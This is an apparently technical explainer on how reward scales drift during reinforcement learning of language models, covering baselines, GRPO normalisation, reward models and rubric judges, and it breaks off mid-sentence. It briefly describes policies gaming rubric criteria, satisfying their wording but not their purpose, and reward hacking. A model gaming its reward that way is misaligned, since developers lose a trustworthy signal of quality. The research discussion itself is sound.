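# Reward signals whose scale drifts during training

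## What a reward score is and how training uses it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of language models use it heavily, after an earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text. In chess, or in a maths exercise with a known answer, a fixed rule supplies the reward, so a success counts the same on the last day of training as on the first. Much of what people ask of a language model, such as a clear explanation or a tactful email, has no such rule, so developers have to build a scoring model, prompt an existing model to give scores, or hire people to do it. Scores from these sources are not guaranteed to keep the same scale, and they can change while the quality of the answers stays the same. This change is called scale drift.

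The policy is the model being trained, which gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. The evaluator is whatever produces the score, and it may be a reward model, an AI judge, or a human rater. A reward model is a network that developers train on comparisons between answers, and it outputs one number per answer.

### One training step

If the policy produces four answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and the evaluator scores them 7, 5, 4 and 4, the average score is 5. The first answer is 2 points above average, the second is at the average, and the other two are 1 point below. The training algorithm changes the policy's weights slightly to make the first answer more probable and the last two less probable, then moves on to other prompts. A run consists of thousands of such steps, sometimes millions.

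Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the update, known as the policy gradient, in one line. With the letters adapted to prompts and answers, it reads:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The advantage, $A$, is how much better the answer scored than a baseline. The update raises the answer's probability if $A$ is positive and lowers it if $A$ is negative, and the size of $A$ scales the update.

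The formula comes from differentiating the average reward on a prompt, which is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its score. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, so the gradient is the average of the score times $\nabla\log\pi$ over answers drawn from the policy. It can therefore be estimated by sampling a few answers. Because the score is only a multiplier, the same algorithm works whether it comes from a reward model, a judge or a person. However, nothing in the update tests whether the score is reliable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, notes that the training methods it compares all trust the reward signal fully, although even PRM800K, a dataset carefully labelled by well-trained annotators, has around 20% of its labels wrong.

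Without a baseline, all four answers in the example would be pushed up, since all four scores are positive. Training would still work on average, because probabilities must sum to one, so an answer with a weaker push loses probability to an answer with a stronger one. A baseline that depends only on the prompt adds exactly zero to the expected update. But an estimate from four samples is noisy, and much of the noise comes from which answers happened to be sampled. Subtracting the baseline removes a good deal of that noise.

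### Two baselines: a learned prediction and a group mean

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, called the value function. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO for reinforcement learning in general, and it later became the standard choice for training language models on human feedback. At every token (a word or piece of a word), the value function predicts how much reward is still to come. It learns by regression on the rewards that actually arrived. The advantage at a token is the actual outcome minus the prediction. In an illustration in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an answer ends with a score of 0.73, while the prediction climbs from 0.45 near the start to 0.73 at the end. The early tokens have an advantage of 0.28, and the last token has an advantage of zero.

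PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the policy produced it, and stops rewarding further change once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. With a band of 20%, PPO stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token from a good answer once it has risen by a fifth.

The value function is expensive. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that this extra network is typically as large as the policy itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced in 2024, does without it. The policy answers the same prompt many times (64 times in that paper), and the group serves as its own baseline. For answer $i$ with score $r_i$:

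$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This is group normalisation. In the sky example, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, and every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The division expresses each score in units of the group's spread, whatever units the evaluator used. Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores are identical. GRPO keeps PPO's band on the probability ratio. It usually needs more answers per prompt than PPO does, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how its score compares with the others in its group.

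A value-function baseline depends on the evaluator's scores from earlier batches, while a group-mean baseline uses only the current scores for each prompt.

### How a reward model gets its numbers

People find it hard to say whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7, and easier to say which of two answers is better. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the course that goes with his textbook, almost everyone in practice trains reward models on pairwise comparisons and keeps absolute ratings on the side. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns those comparisons into scores. It gives each item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as $e^r$, the formula becomes

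$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, replace the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights until the formula gives the human choices in the dataset as high a probability as possible. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) documents an early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which the labellers agreed with one another.

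If answer A has a score of 3 and answer B has a score of 1, the difference is 2, and the formula gives A an 88% chance of winning. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the difference nor the chance, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the new scores from the old ones. Doubling the original scores to 6 and 2 raises the chance to 98%, which is a different prediction about people's preferences that data can contradict. Comparisons therefore provide evidence about the size of the gap between scores, but not about where zero lies.

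The scores can also shift by a different amount for each prompt. Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, and hardly ever compare an answer about cooking with one about algebra. A reward model could therefore score all cooking answers around 50 and all algebra answers around −3 and fit the data just as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function of the prompt, $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$, and show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences.

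Developers set the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that answers written by the labellers scored 0 on average. This fixes one constant for the whole model but doesn't change the offsets between prompts. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the prompt-dependent offset as one reason why a reward model's absolute scale can drift during training. The other is that weak labels let the scores grow ever larger, with overconfident gaps between them. To counter the drift, the researchers added a penalty on large scores, whether positive or negative. They tested it by sampling up to 32 answers to each maths problem and keeping the one with the highest score. Accuracy rose with the number of answers and levelled off when the penalty was used, but without it accuracy peaked early and eventually fell below that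 of picking at random. The inflated gaps probably explain this result, which is also the researchers' guess. The offset cannot explain it, because it is the same for every answer to a given problem and so doesn't affect which one scores highest.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that any transformation of the scores that preserves their order is acceptable for picking the better answer. Policy-gradient training also depends on the scale of the scores, because the size of the advantage determines how much each answer contributes to the gradient.

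### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

A reward model is only dependable on answers that resemble the ones it was trained on. A policy in pursuit of high scores will tend to leave that region, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model:

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and an answer scoring 7 is now twenty times as probable as it was under the starting model. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the reward falls to 6.7. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward in this way, token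 by token, whereas GRPO normally includes it in the training objective as a separate term.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point of their own method. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt has no effect after rescaling, which is how they show that equivalent reward functions share the same best policy. The size of the gaps between scores still matters. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores are one point apart, the better one ends up about 7 times as likely as the other at a $\beta$ of 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. $\beta$ determines how much a one-point gap changes the probabilities, and developers choose it with a particular scale of points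 in mind.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many developers who train models to reason on problems with checkable answers have stopped using the penalty entirely. The penalty is less necessary when the reward comes from a checker than when it comes from a learned evaluator.

### AI judges and rubrics

Instead of training a reward model, developers can prompt an existing language model to act as a judge. The prompt contains instructions, the user's question and one or more answers, and the judge returns a verdict or a number. A single overall score gives little indication of what it is based on, so much recent work supplies a rubric, a list of weighted criteria often written for the individual question. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the basic form of the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each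 criterion.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the reward from a weighted list of criteria, and a judge answers yes or no on each one. Desirable properties have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. An answer earns credit for each desirable property it has and each undesirable one it avoids. For example, a medical question might have three criteria: names the right dose (weight 5), mentions the main side effect (3), and recommends an unnecessary antibiotic (−2). An answer that gives the right dose, omits the side effect and doesn't recommend the antibiotic earns 5 + 0 + 2 out of 10, a reward of 0.7. GRPO then uses the 0.7 as it would any other score.

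The criteria often come from a language model too. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific prompt, using reference answers, and labelled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria, in which a small Gemini model did the scoring for around $12 over 50 steps. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts stayed unmet. To check whether the gains depended on the judge, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini grade fresh answers from the model before and after training. This check also showed improvement, but they call it inconclusive because both the answers and the judge had changed.

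Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a rubric score has a fixed minimum and maximum. It still depends on how the judge interprets each criterion, and Shan and Shao point out that wording and formatting alone can affect the score.

### When the evaluator changes

The formulas above use each score as given, without adjusting for when it was produced. Evaluators do change during training, sometimes by design. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant in which the reward model keeps training on the policy's latest answers, with 10% older data mixed in, because the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the policy. Training on comparisons alone does not fix the zero point of the scores, so it can move when the reward model is updated. Some rubric systems also revise their criteria as the policy improves. Human preferences can change too. Lambert lists preference drift during and after labelling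 as one way real people depart from the theory behind a single reward number, and he describes a learned reward model as "a moving, noisy proxy". The convergence guarantees of classical reinforcement learning assume a fixed reward function.

If the reward scale drifts during a run, two answers of different quality may both score 7, one in the first week and the other in the third. The drift may have added the same amount to every score, stretched the scores, or affected some kinds of answer differently from others. If a 7 means something different in week three than in week one, does the model still learn the right thing?

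## What it means for a reward scale to drift

Whether a 7 in the third week of training means the same as a 7 in the first depends on how the evaluator turns quality into numbers. Write $q$ for the true quality of an answer. Its score at time $t$ is then

$$s_t = f_t(q) + \text{noise}$$

The function $f_t$ is the scale, which gives the average score at time $t$ of answers whose quality is $q$. The noise covers everything that varies from one answer, or one call to the judge, to the next. Scale drift is a change in $f_t$. Developers can't plot $f_t$, because nobody observes true quality directly and people often disagree about it, but it helps them think clearly about drift.

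Noise can put answers in the wrong order without any drift. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model for virtual try-on, or dressing a photographed person in a chosen garment. In one version of the reward, an AI judge listed the errors in each image. One image left out the dress's long sleeves, but the judge found no errors and it earned a perfect 1.000. A better image, with the sleeves, earned 0.874 because the judge noticed two small flaws. Both images came from the same batch and had the same judge, so the mistake came from the judge's inconsistency rather than a change in its scale.

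### Five kinds of drift

In the earlier example, an evaluator gave four answers to "Why is the sky blue?" scores of 7, 5, 4 and 4. Suppose these scores reflect the answers' quality exactly, and that some weeks later the evaluator scores four answers that match the first four in quality.

| Kind of drift | What happens to the scale | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Every score rises or falls by the same amount | 8, 6, 5, 5 |
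| Stretch | The same positive factor multiplies every score | 14, 10, 8, 8 |
| Compression | Different qualities get nearly equal scores | 9.8, 9.7, 9.6, 9.6 |
| Uneven drift | Scores move by different amounts for different prompts, criteria or kinds of answer | 7, 5, 5, 4 |
| Reordering | A worse answer outscores a better one | 5, 7, 4, 4 |

Stretching a scale preserves the proportions between gaps. The best answer was 2 points ahead of the second, which was 1 point ahead of the others, so doubling the scores makes these gaps 4 and 2. Compression distorts the proportions and can erase the gaps entirely. A judge restricted to whole numbers would give all four answers a 10, and no later adjustment of the scores could separate them.

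In the row for uneven drift, the evaluator has started to add a point for bulleted lists, and only the third answer has one. The third and fourth answers are equally good, so no function of quality alone could give them different scores. The scale now also depends on the kind of answer, so $f_t(q)$ becomes $f_t(q, k)$, where $k$ is the kind. If the bonus grew to two points, the third answer would score 6 and overtake the second, so the drift would also reorder the answers. By contrast, if the drift is uneven only between prompts, so that every answer about the sky gains a point and every answer about algebra keeps its score, the order within each prompt stays the same.

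Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, offer a simple model of how these changes could arise inside a judge. The judge assesses an answer on several criteria, $z$, multiplies them by weights, $w$, adds an offset, $b$, and converts the total into a score with an increasing function, $g$:

$$s = g(w^\top z + b)$$

A change in $b$ moves every total by the same amount. A flatter $g$ compresses the scores. A change in the weights can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose answer A gets 8 for accuracy and 4 for style, while B gets 5 and 9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and style 0.3, A scores higher, 6.8 to 6.2. If the weights become 0.4 and 0.6, B scores higher, 7.4 to 5.6. The new totals can't be calculated from the old ones alone, because two answers with equal old totals can have different new totals.

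Zhang and Yang looked for these changes in three pairs of successive open-weight models, which scored the same 348 proposals for machine learning research. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Zhang and Yang classify this as mostly a moved origin, which this report calls a shift. That classification is rather generous, because 37% of the proposals that Qwen 3.5 placed in the top 30% fell out of that group under Qwen 3.6, which a pure shift could not cause. Some of that turnover is presumably noise, since the judges' outputs were randomly sampled.

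When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced 3.1 as the judge, scores became severely compressed, with 93% of the proposals in the main pool receiving the same score. The new judge still wrote reasons specific to each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, its defect counts separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than 3.1's did. The failure was therefore in converting the assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, and version 3.2's scores didn't collapse at all on a code review task. Compression can therefore depend on the prompt and the task as well as the model.

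Gemma 4 was only slightly stricter than Gemma 3 on the main pool, and the difference could have been chance. But the gap between the two versions changed sign between stronger and weaker proposals. Stretching the scale and shifting it down would have this effect, because together they can raise high scores and lower low ones while barely changing the average. Other changes could produce the same pattern, and the average would not show it whatever the cause.

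### What makes the scale move

The most obvious cause of drift is that someone replaces the evaluator or changes its prompt. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the effect of replacement on 977 Brazilian practice essays scored from 0 to 1000. All five version changes in the study altered the judges' severity, which is how harshly a rater maps quality onto the scale, by up to 133 points. The term comes from educational measurement, where researchers have long documented both severity and drift in human graders. Developers don't always choose when to replace an evaluator. Partway through the study, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and its endpoint began rejecting requests.

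Sunkavalli had predicted that severity could change while agreement with human scores stayed the same. In four of the five cases, agreement changed too. This may not indicate anything worse than a pure shift in severity, because the measure of agreement, quadratically weighted kappa, also changes when one rater is consistently harsher than another.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, reports average scores for individual criteria on about 1,500 assistant answers, each scored between 0 and 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average for helpfulness by 0.064 and for verbosity by 0.072, but lowered correctness by 0.008. Li also tested the original model with a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower score when undecided between two. This lowered helpfulness by 0.152 and complexity by 0.043, but raised verbosity by 0.025.

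These changes differ across criteria, but they can still shift every final reward by the same amount. If a developer scores every answer on the same five criteria with fixed weights, five constant offsets add up to one constant offset. If each question has its own rubric, the offsets add up differently from one question to the next. The changes in Li's data were also not all constant offsets. After the change of model, the correlation between old and new verbosity scores was only 0.46, so the new judge must have shifted the scores of individual answers by quite different amounts.

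Replacing the judge can change scores greatly. In the virtual try-on study, Ikezogwo and colleagues evaluated their models with GPT-5 and then with Qwen3.6, on photographs where another person is wearing the garment. Their starting model's average rubric score was 0.811 under GPT-5 and 0.087 under Qwen. The four models kept the same order, but the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 0.072 to 0.023.

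Retraining the reward model, as in the DeepSeekMath variant described earlier, can also make the scale drift, because each update may alter the scores of answers whose quality has not changed.

The scale can also drift when the evaluator doesn't change. A frozen reward model always gives the same text the same score, but $f_t(q)$ is an average over the answers of quality $q$ that the policy produces at time $t$, and training changes which answers those are. Suppose a frozen reward model adds one point for a bulleted list. Early in training, 10% of the policy's quality-5 answers contain a list, so their average score is 5.1. Later, 90% do, so the average rises to 5.9, even though the reward model would still give the early answers their original scores.

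*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measured how unfamiliar answers affect a frozen reward model. The model picked the better of two English summaries 72.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 65.7% on average when the summaries were translated into French, Spanish and German, and to 70.3% when only the texts to be summarised were translated. The lost accuracy is a form of reordering, since the reward model ranked more pairs the wrong way round. On the translated summaries, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy also grew from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points. Translation is a crude stand-in for what a policy does during training, but changing the answers reduced accuracy more than changing the prompts did, and the answers are what training changes.

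### Different uses of the word "drift"

Researchers use "judge drift" in two senses. Li uses the term for a change in how the judge scores, caused by a new version or a new prompt. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) define it as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human policy when the cases change.

Their experiments include streams of 500 chatbot turns in which the typical human score changes abruptly after item 214. In one set-up, a procedure periodically rewrote the judge's rubric using human scores for earlier items, but it made no revision between item 164 and the end of item 264. Over that stretch, the judge's typical error, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 0.38 before the change in human scores to 0.67 after it. The model and prompt stayed the same, so only the items being scored could have caused the increase. Li's method, which regularly rescores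 fixed answers with human labels, would detect a new judge but would miss this kind of failure.

Shan and Shao use a third term, "semantic drift", for a criterion whose meaning changes during training although its wording does not. Their survey names three causes:

- **Distribution shift.** As the policy improves, the judge applies the criterion to different answers. "Factual accuracy" is a different test for a model that is mostly right than for one that is mostly wrong.
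- **Criterion gaming.** The policy learns to satisfy the wording of a criterion and not its purpose. Their example is Constitutional AI, a method of training on written principles, where too much optimisation led to boilerplate and overly harsh responses.
- **An evolving evaluator.** Developers update the judge or reward model on new answers, so the function that applies the criterion changes.

Distribution shift and criterion gaming can both occur with a frozen evaluator. The evidence for distribution shift is weaker than Shan and Shao suggest. They cite as direct evidence EvoLM, a system whose rubrics changed from vague instructions about mathematical accuracy to specific facts such as the correct answer to a problem. But the text of EvoLM's rubrics changed, and their definition concerns criteria whose text stays the same. However, they class their overall account of semantic drift as a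 "literature-grounded synthesis", which they rank below established findings such as the sensitivity of judges to prompts. They also propose measuring semantic drift by rescoring fixed answers, and say this measure has yet to be validated empirically.

### Better answers or a more lenient evaluator

Suppose the average score in a training run rises from 6 to 7. Developers would like to read this as an improvement in the policy. In the simplest case, where the scale can only shift, the average score is the average quality plus the current offset:

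$$\bar{s}_t = \bar{q}_t + b_t$$

The 1-point rise in the mean score $\bar{s}_t$ could mean that mean quality $\bar{q}_t$ rose by 1 and the evaluator's offset $b_t$ stayed at zero. Quality could also have stayed the same while the evaluator became 1 point more lenient, or fallen by half a point while the offset rose by 1.5. All of these histories produce the same scores. This is an identification problem, because scoring more answers gives a more precise estimate of $\bar{s}_t$ but cannot show how much of the change came from $\bar{q}_t$ and how much from $b_t$.

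The distribution of scores can be as ambiguous as their average. If most scores are near the maximum, the evaluator may have compressed its scale, or the policy may have learned to give uniformly excellent answers. Zhang and Yang could tell that Mistral's scale had collapsed because both versions had scored the same proposals. In ordinary training, by contrast, the policy writes new answers at every step, and the evaluator may be changing at the same time.

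Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use the term "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" for one form of the problem, in which a score can change because the evaluator changed, even though the answers did not. In Sunkavalli's data, a change of judge alone would have made a group of students appear to have declined by 133 points, although the essays were identical. Li describes a similar problem for a company that monitors a product with an AI judge. When the average score drops, the company could roll back a working product, or it could blame the judge and leave a real fault in place.

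A developer needs information beyond the scores recorded during training to tell the two explanations apart. Rescoring fixed answers can show that the evaluator has changed, but detecting that a frozen evaluator has begun to overrate a new style of answer requires a trusted judgement of the new answers.

### The virtual try-on study

Ikezogwo and colleagues claim that a judge's standard moved during training. In the rubric part of their study, GPT-5-mini wrote 18 to 30 criteria for each pair of photographs, one of the person and one of the garment. It then marked every generated image as passing or failing each criterion. The share of failed criteria was 11% in steps 1 to 5 and 14% in steps 6 to 19. It dropped to 3% around step 40, returned to 15% by step 60, and reached 19% by the end of the run. The researchers conclude that the same judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality,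 and that the reward was "non-stationary rather than merely noisy".

This conclusion holds only if the images were of similar quality, and the study's measurements suggest they were not. Once training was over, GPT-5 counted the errors in images from different stages, weighting serious errors more heavily. For garments photographed flat, the weighted count was 6.02 before reinforcement learning, 5.06 at step 40 and 5.60 at step 60. The images improved and then got worse as the fail rate fell and then rose, so an unchanged judge would produce the same pattern. The researchers attribute the 3% to the judge passing nearly everything once the model had improved.

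The fail rate fell by more than three quarters between its early peak and step 40, while the error count fell by only about a sixth. The two need not move in proportion, because if many images are just short of passing, a small improvement can make a large number of them pass.

The comparison between the start of training and step 60 supports the claim best. The fail rate was slightly higher at step 60, although the images were probably no worse. GPT-5 found fewer errors than at the start for flat garments, and almost the same number for garments worn by another person (5.53 against 5.49). Qwen found a clear improvement for the worn garments, from 7.11 to 5.91. If the judge had become stricter, we would expect a higher fail rate even though the images were as good or better.

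However, the fail rates differ by only one to four percentage points, and the judge wrote a new rubric for every pair of photographs, so the criteria at step 60 were different from those at step 1. With about 24 images scored per step, each step also covered only a few pairs, and a run of difficult garments or demanding rubrics could explain a difference this small. The 19% at the end is harder to interpret because the error counts reported during training stop at step 60. The rubric-trained model tended to blur fabric textures, so its later images may have deserved to fail more often.

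GPT-5-mini may have changed too. The researchers accessed it through an API, and they warn that an update to the model could silently alter the reward. But the fail rates do not establish that the judge's standard changed, because the images and criteria also changed. A direct test would be to have the judge mark the same images against the same criteria at several points in the run. If the fail rate on those images still rose from 3% to 15%, the judge must have changed.

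## When drift leaves the training update unchanged

Developers often can't tell whether an evaluator has drifted, but some kinds of drift don't change the training update. The update depends on how the scores for answers to the same prompt compare, so a change that affects them all equally can cancel out. How much cancels depends on how the training algorithm processes the scores before using them.

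### A shift common to every answer

Suppose the evaluator adds a constant $b$ to the score of every answer to a prompt $x$. The expected update averages the score times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy's answers, so the shift adds one term to it, and the term is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; b\, \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

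The first step uses $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$. The last two steps hold because the probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are. Training can move probability from one answer to another but can't increase the total, so giving every answer the same bonus doesn't favour any direction.

*ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that zoom into very large photographs, proves a more general version in which $b$ can be any quantity that is independent of the sampled answer. It can differ between prompts and training steps. If a reward model scores all cooking answers around 50 and all algebra answers around −3, that difference in average score therefore doesn't change the expected update.

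*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. If training moves a little probability from one answer to another, the average score changes by the probability moved times the gap between their scores. In the sky example, moving one percentage point of probability from an answer scoring 4 to the answer scoring 7 raises the average by 0.03. If every score rises by 1, the two scores become 5 and 8, and the gain is still 0.03.

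The extra term is zero only on average, and in a single batch it can be far from zero. For example, suppose a policy has two equally likely answers and one weight that sets the log-odds between them. The good answer scores 3 and the bad one scores 1. With no baseline, sampling the good answer pushes the weight up by 1.5 and sampling the bad one pushes it down by 0.5, so the average push is 0.5 upwards. If the evaluator adds 10 to both scores, the pushes become 6.5 up and 5.5 down. The average is still 0.5, but the standard deviation rises from 1 to 6, so estimating the average equally well would take 36 times as many samples. An algorithm without a baseline could therefore fail in practice after a large shift, even though its expected update is unchanged.

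Subtracting the group mean solves this, because the mean also rises by $b$ and each difference stays the same in every batch. The proof doesn't strictly cover this baseline, since the group mean includes the score of the answer it is subtracted from. Lin and colleagues show that including that score only changes the result by a constant factor. With $n$ answers, the result is $(n-1)/n$ times what it would be if we subtracted the mean of the other answers, or three quarters for a group of four.

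PPO's value function responds more slowly. After a sudden shift, it still predicts rewards on the old scale, so the shift remains in the advantages until the value function learns the new scale. By the same proof, this adds noise but doesn't change the expected gradient on the first pass over a batch. On later passes, PPO's limit on probability changes takes effect. The limit works differently for positive and negative advantages, so a shift large enough to make every advantage positive can change the update.

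### Rewards at every step

The proof also assumes that the shift is added to an answer's total only once. In many reinforcement learning tasks, the agent receives a reward at every step and tries to maximize the total. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, point out that a constant added to each reward then makes the total depend on the episode's length. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it leaves a maze. Its best policy is to leave quickly. If every reward rises by 2, each step earns 1 point, and the best policy is to stay in the maze as long as possible. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) likewise notes that a reward shift changes the optimal policy in any task with true end states.

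Language models usually receive one score for a whole answer, so the problem doesn't arise. It can arise when an evaluator scores each step of a worked solution and the developer adds up the scores. If the evaluator becomes more lenient by 0.1 per step, a five-step solution gains 0.5 and a ten-step solution gains 1. An equal shift in the step scores thus becomes uneven drift in the answer scores, which rewards length. Averaging the step scores instead would turn this back into a common shift of 0.1.

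### How group normalisation removes a stretch

Suppose the evaluator now multiplies every score in a group by a positive factor $a$ as well as adding $b$. The group mean $\bar r$ becomes $a\bar r + b$. The standard deviation ignores $b$ and becomes $a$ times as large. The normalised advantage is

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a \bar r + b)}{a\,\text{std}(r)} \;=\; \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

which is what it was before the drift.

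Four answers with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the scale drifts so that a score of $r$ becomes $1.5r + 3$, the scores become 6, 9, 12 and 15, with a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.35, and the advantages stay the same. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation removes the added 3 but not the factor of 1.5, so the advantages go from −3, −1, 1 and 3 to −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5.

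As Lin and colleagues note, $a$ and $b$ can differ for every group. The evaluator could stretch its scores for cooking and shrink them for algebra, and GRPO's advantages would not change.

The constant that implementations add to the standard deviation makes the invariance slightly inexact. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) shows that the old and new advantages are still positive multiples of each other. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantages in the example would differ by less than 0.002%. The constant starts to matter when drift shrinks a group's standard deviation to about the size of the constant. When both are 0.0001, the constant halves the advantages.

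Some algorithms don't divide by the group's own standard deviation, so a stretch in the scores can change their update. Lin and colleagues divide every advantage by the root mean square of the advantages in the whole batch. This removes a stretch that is the same for every prompt, but if the evaluator stretches one prompt's scores more than the others', that prompt gets more weight in the update. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the group mean and multiplies by a fixed 6, because dividing by the standard deviation would give scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 the same advantages as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Since the multiplier is fixed, any stretch in the scores carries through to the update.

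Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, appear to contradict the result above. They prove that the order of answers under GRPO is *not* invariant when rewards are transformed to $ar + b$. But their reward is a sum of several parts, each with its own factor. Suppose translation A scores 8 for accuracy and 3 for readability, and translation B scores 5 for both. A has the higher total, 11 to 10. If the evaluator doubles its readability scores, B leads 15 to 14, and normalising the totals can't bring back the original order. MO-GRPO normalises each part within the group before adding the parts, which restores the invariance.

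Normalisation also doesn't correct a change that affects only one answer, and it spreads the error to the others. If the top score in the group of 2, 4, 6 and 8 rises to 12, the advantage of the third answer drops from 0.45 to zero, although its own score hasn't changed. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such errors by having the same grader score the same groups of answers twice. Their method keeps some groups for training and discards others. The two scorings produced updates more than 90 degrees apart in 3.5% of the groups it kept and 11.8% of those it discarded. Under GRPO, shifting or stretching every score in a group by the same amount cannot do this, so a grader's ordinary inconsistency can damage an update more than a large but uniform drift.

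### A stretch as a change of step size

When the algorithm doesn't remove a stretch, every advantage is $a$ times as large, and so is the gradient. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by $a$, so the policy moves further in the same direction. Schaul and colleagues observe that scaling the rewards, the losses or the gradients often has the same effect in a simple agent. They name adaptive optimisers among the components that complicate this.

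Developers generally train language models with an adaptive optimiser, most often Adam or a variant of it. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $m$, and a running average of its square, $v$. It then moves the weight by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$. Multiplying every gradient by $a$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by $a$, so the step stays the same size.

Adam takes time to adjust if the stretch begins mid-run. Its default settings average the gradient over roughly the last 10 steps and the squared gradient over roughly the last 1,000. If the evaluator suddenly doubles all its scores, then after 30 steps $m$ has almost doubled but $v$ has hardly changed, so Adam's updates are nearly twice their old size. After 1,000 steps they are still about 18% too large, assuming the gradients would otherwise have kept their typical size. A run of a few hundred steps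 would end before then. The error is smaller when the drift is slow. If the scores grew steadily by 10% over 10,000 steps, the updates would be only about 1% too large, but if the same growth took 1,000 steps, they would be about 6% too large by the end.

Adam rescales each weight's gradient after the contributions from all the prompts in the batch have been combined. If the scale of the evaluator's scores grows only for algebra, the algebra prompts gain influence over the update, and Adam can't correct this.

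### A stretch as a weaker KL penalty

A KL penalty is a second thing that Adam can't correct for, because a stretch multiplies the reward and leaves the penalty as it was. Factoring out $a$ gives

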